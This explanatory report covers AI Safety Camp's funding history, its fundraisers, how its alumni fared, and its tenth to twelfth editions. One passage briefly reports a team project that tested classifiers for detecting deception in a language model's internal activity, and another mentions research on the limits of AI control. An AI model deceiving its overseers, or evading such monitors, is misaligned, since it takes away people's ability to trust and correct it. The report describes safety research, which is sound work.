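The total is about $1.4 million, and two projects account for almost two thirds of it. The $305K went to research on the limits of AI control that Ellen himself leads, so it is weak evidence of what the camp does for newcomers. The $594K all went to a project on policy for high-risk AI. The later editions appear to have done better, even though the ninth had ended only eight months earlier, but without these two projects the list shows no clear trend.

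The policy project is still good evidence for the research-lead format, since it came from the first edition to use that format. SFF gave the project $184K and Open Philanthropy gave it $200K, although both had passed over the camp itself. But its team was one of fourteen that the organisers described in *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, and a single success is compatible with Habryka liking only a few of the projects.

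The same fundraiser reports 43 jobs and 10 new organisations among alumni. It adds to the earlier list one paper on preventing people from fine-tuning a model for harmful purposes. These totals show that many alumni stayed in the field, but not how many would have done so without the camp.

### A paid assessment and a few exceptional people

Kwa also objected that the organisers had commissioned Arb's study. In the LessWrong discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, another commenter argued that people rarely criticise whoever is paying them, even if they expect no further work, because they feel indebted. Ellen agreed and advised readers to treat the report with some scepticism. Linsefors said they had wanted to test their own beliefs and would not have wanted Arb to hide anything bad. Bushnaq asked who else would have paid for a study.

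She pointed to two evaluations that the camp had not commissioned: Steiner's interviews and Daniel Filan's survey of alignment resources. According to *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, the camp ranked highest for average usefulness in Filan's survey. Arb's study is most open to bias in the step from 21 people to 8, which required judging whose career the camp had changed. But Arb published the counts behind its estimate, so a sceptical reader can recalculate it with a lower rate.

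Kwa's last objection, which is harder to answer, is that a few researchers produce most of the valuable work in a field, so the number of new researchers is a poor measure of the value of their work. He wanted someone to assess all the research by recent alumni, but did not have time to do it himself. Linsefors agreed that this was important. She wrote that the camp had some very successful alumni, but that she was less certain how many would have succeeded without it.

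Arb's strongest case from the survey was Bushnaq, by then a research scientist at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and its strongest from the career search was Alex Mallen, then at EleutherAI, an open research group. If the camp made the difference for one or two people like them, that could justify several years of the cheap budget, but if they would have become researchers without it, its effect on the other new researchers might not be worth much. Linsefors had asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni for a second report, but Arb does not seem to have published one.

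### What former participants said

Bushnaq wrote that without the camp there was "a good chance" he would never have entered the field. He thought four of the six people on his team at Apollo had attended an edition. Leech said the camp had mainly given him the confidence to try, and guessed that about a quarter of his group had needed this.

People from the research-lead editions gave similar accounts. Marcel Mir joined the ninth edition after a law degree and worked on a way for AI developers to disclose copyrighted training data under EU law. The team submitted its proposal to an EU consultation, and Mir was about to start a job at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Brussels. Williams, who had limited experience when the camp accepted their idea, reported that two team members had since switched their focus to AI safety. A member of the eighth edition's AI Standards Lab team thought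 the lab would not exist without the camp.

Most of these people were commenting on a fundraiser post or a study of the camp, where satisfied alumni are the most likely to appear. People who lost interest in AI safety mostly don't read such posts. Bushnaq's colleagues are an even more selective sample, since everyone at Apollo already worked in the field. But Linsefors mentioned one participant in the eighth edition who regretted joining because the time would have been better spent learning other things. Leong found the camp very valuable but wanted it to filter projects more strictly, because newcomers are still learning to judge what is useful. Linsefors replied that a plausible account of a project's impact was already one of the main criteria.

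The discussion changed at least one reader's mind. This person first found Kwa's comment helpful, but later found the replies more helpful. They wrote that a healthy field needs several introductory programs, so the comparison with MATS was not very useful, and that a lack of papers was unsurprising in a program for beginners. They also decided that the independence of the assessment was not crucial. The first two points are convincing, but the third is less so because the main estimate depends on judgement and nobody independent has checked it.

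### The 2025 and 2026 editions

Demand grew after the appeal. The tenth edition, in early 2025, had 32 projects and received 405 applications, 65% more than the year before. Its results were mixed, as one would expect from a camp with a low bar. One team found that GPT-2, an early language model, relies heavily on punctuation marks in its internal processing, while two newer models do so much less or not at all. Another tested simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, and found they did about as well as asking a second model to judge. A third got inconclusive results from some of its experiments, and a campaigning team spent three months handing out flyers in San Francisco.

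*AI Safety Camp 11* announced the next edition for January to April 2026. Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's event listing, *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*, reports 27 projects. The organisers do not seem to have published an overview of that edition's results. No one seems to have repeated Arb's career search for the editions run by research leads, although Holton suggested in January 2024 that the eighth edition would be large enough to study on its own.

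## Did the camp continue, and who paid for it?

The camp continued, with a tenth edition in early 2025 and an eleventh in early 2026, and it was due to start recruiting teams in November 2026 for a twelfth. Private donors kept it open in 2024. From 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was its largest known funder, although the source of some of the tenth edition's money is unclear.

### The first fundraiser

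By the January 2024 appeal, donors on Manifund had pledged a quarter of the minimum. Ellen recalled a year later that the organisers had asked the site's staff for two more weeks so that the fundraiser would not lapse. The extra time was enough to reach the minimum. One donor, Alexander Mont, wrote of adding a little more "to get it over the line", and the fundraiser went on to raise $65.5K. Other private donors gave $7.5K, which probably includes the €5K that had arrived before the appeal.

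About $58K of the Manifund money came after the appeal, compared with $7K in the six weeks before it. Austin Chen, who approved the project for Manifund, called the appeal excellent in a comment on the fundraiser. He was pleased that the money came from many members of the effective altruism movement rather than one established funder. The approaching deadline must have helped too, since people often put off giving until they have to decide.

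The total was slightly more than the cheaper $58K budget. On 29 April 2024 Linsefors announced a tenth edition and wrote that the campaign had raised "just enough" to pay her and Ellen to run it. When a reader asked how sure she was, she replied that the money was already in their bank accounts. She offered to bet anyone that the edition would happen, at ten-to-one odds in the other person's favour. But the stipend fund was empty or nearly empty, and she said the camp's future after the tenth edition was uncertain.

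### The money found in summer 2024

Around July 2024, Ellen wrote on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page that the organisers had "found funds" for back pay and for the tenth edition's salaries. Some money was left over for participants from low-income countries and for a third organiser on a trial basis. He did not say where the money came from.

Part of the money may have come from SFF. In 2024, individual SFF advisers gave the camp $30K in speculation grants, which are smaller and faster than grants from the main round. But the tenth edition cost $189K, according to the camp's published final accounts: $110K for three organisers' salaries, $76K for stipends, and $3K for software and reimbursements. In his next fundraiser, Ellen listed $103K raised over the previous twelve months, including the speculation grants, so the funding for about $86K of the cost is unexplained.

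The organisers may have released some of the $255K they had frozen after FTX collapsed. They already had this money, which would explain the word "found" and why Ellen did not list it as money raised. The timing also fits, because the FTX estate's finances had improved by then. But the deadline for claims against grantees was still four months away, and Ellen reported only about $21K in surplus funds that winter. The money could also have been an anonymous gift that he left off the list.

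The camp also applied to SFF's main round but got nothing. Ellen relayed two pieces of feedback. One person wrote, "I'm a big believer in this project". The second was a general explanation that about 100 projects had overwhelmed SFF, and that money was tighter because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding the rationalist community, the network around the forum LessWrong that overlaps heavily with AI safety. This is plausible, but it would apply to almost any applicant, so it does not explain why SFF chose other projects over the camp.

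### The tenth edition

By August 2024 the camp had a third organiser, Robert Kralisch, an independent alignment researcher. He signed the call for project leads with the other two (Linsefors, Ellen and Kralisch (2024), in *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp (Virtual Edition, 2025)*). LTFF had paid for some of his earlier research.

The tenth edition ran from January to April 2025. Applications rose by 65%, but the number of projects rose by only 19%, to 32. Team members promised at least ten hours a week, twice the minimum for the ninth edition. In the comments on *AI Safety Camp 10*, the call for team members, an organiser said people could join only one team because those who had joined more usually ran out of time and dropped out of one.

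Most team members did this work without a stipend. The camp offered stipends to research leads and to team members in low-income countries. Ellen had estimated that stipends would cost at most $36K for the leads and $28K for the team members in low-income countries, and up to $78K more for everyone else. The final stipend bill was $12K above his combined estimate for the first two groups. The 9% administration fee would account for about half of the difference.

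The edition cost $189K, more than three times the cheap budget from December 2023 but well below the $313K version. The organisers received $110K in salaries, much more than they had feared, compared with $126K for three people in the larger budget. If the camp turned 5–10% of 100 participants into new researchers, as Arb Research estimated for similar editions, each new researcher would have cost about $19K–$38K. That is less than the $53K average for a year's training grant from LTFF, but well above the $6K–$12K projected under the cheap budget.

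### The second appeal

The organisers were short of money again before the tenth edition had started. Ellen opened a fundraiser for the eleventh in December 2024, and on 21 January 2025 he published *We don't want to post again "This might be the last AI Safety Camp"*. The fundraiser had raised $6K and would fail unless it reached $15K by 1 February. He repeated the previous year's warning that restarting the camp would be hard.

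This time he offered donors four levels:

| Raised | Projects | What the money would add |
|---|---|---|
| $15K | 10 | a basic income for Ellen and Kralisch, but no full edition |
| $40K | 25 | a full edition with two organisers |
| $70K | 35 | a third organiser |
| $300K | 40 | stipends |

The two lowest funding levels depended on the $21K surplus from past editions. With that surplus, raising $15K would pay each organiser $18K, and raising $40K would pay each $30.5K. At the lower level, the organisers would support some projects informally and stay available until grantmakers had more money. Donors could see what their money would fund more clearly than they could from the previous year's single minimum.

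The last step was much harder to justify. It would cost another $230K and add only five projects, although it would also help people who could not otherwise afford to take part. A commenter, John Salter, suspected that stipends made up over 80% of the cost and brought less than 20% of the benefit. Linsefors mostly agreed, estimating that stipends brought not much more than 20% of the value. She thought saving the money for future editions was probably better than paying stipends outside low-income countries.

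The fundraiser passed its minimum and eventually reached $45,115. The page stayed open, and some of the money came months after the deadline, when Lucius Bushnaq, the camp's most generous public supporter, gave again late in 2025. The money was enough for an eleventh edition but not for a third organiser.

It is hard to say what persuaded most of these donors. The twelve who commented on Ellen's fundraiser had given $8,760 in total, including $5,500 from Bushnaq. About four fifths of the money came from people who gave no public reason. One commenter, Jason, pledged $500 partly because the pledge would count only if others gave about thirty times as much. He was puzzled that larger donors were not interested, but thought this mattered less if enough other people were willing to pay.

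### Why Austin Chen gave only $1,000

Chen explained his hesitation in more detail than any other donor. He gave $1,000 because he thought people who had done good work deserved some support for it. But he had no direct knowledge of the camp's quality and knew few of its past participants, so he relied mostly on what he had read online. He wondered whether the quality had fallen, as Oliver Habryka claimed, or whether the organisers were just worse at raising money that year.

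He also objected to the stop and pause campaigns in Ellen's stream on political grounds, because he thought they caused polarisation. He said that if he had to choose a side, he might decide that "AGI sooner would be good". Ellen replied that each of the last two editions had only about five such projects and about five times as many others. Linsefors said she supported all of the stop and pause projects and had suggested listing them first on the website to give them more attention. Her answer probably did little to reassure Chen, since it meant that Ellen was not alone in supporting the stream.

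Chen also worried that Linsefors was leaving. He suspected a vicious cycle in which organisers leave because there is no funding, and funders stay away because there are no organisers. She answered that she was mainly tired of organising, since she loses inspiration after running the same event a couple of times and finds it draining to continue. She still thought the camp was great and would be sad if it ended.

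Her reason seems sincere, because she had never organised more than a few editions in a row. But the low pay and constant uncertainty probably made the work more tiring. She stayed on as an adviser and vouched for Kralisch, who took over the research projects while Ellen kept the stop and pause projects. She also thought the camp needed three people to run it at its current size.

The change made the camp more dependent on Ellen. Linsefors guessed in early 2025 that without someone committed to it for the long term, the camp would have about a 50% chance each year of closing for lack of a team to run it. Ellen had always been that person. Linsefors thought Kralisch might be able to replace him one day, but it was too early to tell.

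### SFF comes back

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made a larger commitment later in 2025. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the camp for $200,000 of Jaan Tallinn's money. Of this, $90,000 was unconditional, including a $20,000 speculation grant already awarded. The other $110,000 was a pledge to match, dollar for dollar, what the camp raised from other donors by 31 March 2026. The money was for general support, so unlike the earlier $99K, it could pay for salaries.

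SFF's decision process helps explain the change. Each of its evaluators, called recommenders, estimates how valuable another dollar would be to each applicant. Tallinn decides how much to defer to each recommender, a computer program combines these judgements, and he can adjust the result. The system tends to fund projects that at least one recommender is excited about, even if the others are not.

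In 2025 SFF had a main panel of six recommenders and two specialised panels of three, called Fairness and Freedom. The camp's entire $200,000 came from the Freedom panel. The main panel recommended nothing for the camp, and neither did a simulated recommender based on the average of everyone's views. By contrast, MATS received $289,000 from the main panel and nothing from the other two.

Two of the three Freedom recommenders had already praised the camp in public. In November 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read AI commentator, had put it at the top of his recommendations for training programs. Nell Watson had taken projects through several editions and given $200 to the second fundraiser. The third recommender is anonymous. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did not publish who recommended what, so outsiders cannot know whose support was decisive. The process allowed recommenders to object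 publicly to the grant, but none did.

In its appeal for matching donations, AI Safety Camp presented the pledge as a sign of SFF's confidence in the program, which is too generous a reading because nine of the twelve recommenders sat on panels that offered nothing. But since a few enthusiasts were enough to get the camp funded in 2025, the earlier refusals could also have depended heavily on Habryka, who had evaluated it for two funds.

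### The eleventh edition and the matching drive

The eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026 under Ellen and Kralisch. Kralisch accepted 19 of the 31 proposals he evaluated, rejecting almost two fifths, compared with about a fifth in Linsefors's stream two years earlier. The proposals may have been weaker, or he may have been stricter. Ellen's stream doubled to 10 projects, making 29 in all. AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* page listed 27 "public projects", so two may have been private or dropped out.

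The organisers used the matching pledge to look for new donors, and told them that SFF would otherwise keep the money for a while and then spend it elsewhere. A donor's gift would therefore bring the camp twice its amount, but would also divert SFF's half from another project that might have been just as good.

They also changed their minds about earmarking, which Ellen had resisted in early 2025, and let anyone who gave at least $5K choose which area to fund. Three donors gave the first $20K, and two of them gave a combined $15K for stop and pause projects. Ellen's advocacy had put off Chen and others, but it clearly also attracted some donors.

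The organisers planned to spend SFF's matching money on the eleventh edition, for low-income stipends, team expenses and a $10K salary increase. Most of the donations were for later editions. When the organisers posted their appeal for the twelfth edition on the EA Forum, $50K of SFF's matching pledge was left, so donors had probably given about $60K towards the match.

| Edition | Private donors | SFF | Source unknown |
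|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | $73K | $30K | about $86K |
| 11th | $45K | $90K | |
| 11th and 12th, matching drive | about $60K by early 2026 | the same amount, up to $110K | |

The last two rows may overlap slightly, because the eleventh edition's fundraiser was still taking donations after SFF made its offer.

### The twelfth edition

AI Safety Camp opened the fundraiser for its twelfth edition in January 2026, with a minimum of $20K and a goal of $90K (Ellen, *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*). With matching, $90K in donations would become $180K. AI Safety Camp said that the first $126K would cover salaries and project support, including up to $1K per project for tools and computing. The rest would let the organisers plan further ahead and look for a third person. Unlike the two earlier appeals, this one did not threaten closure.

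One donor, Erik Leklem, was taking part in a project on building public movements for safer AI in the camp's eleventh edition. He wrote that the camp had been a big part of his decision to move from a US government career into AI safety, and that he hoped his gift would help slow down AI development. The organisers do not seem to have announced the fundraiser's final total.

The twelfth edition was nevertheless going ahead that autumn. On 4 November 2026, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) listed team applications as opening on 13 November and closing on 29 November. The camp normally opens these only after accepting projects, so the organisers had probably chosen them by then.
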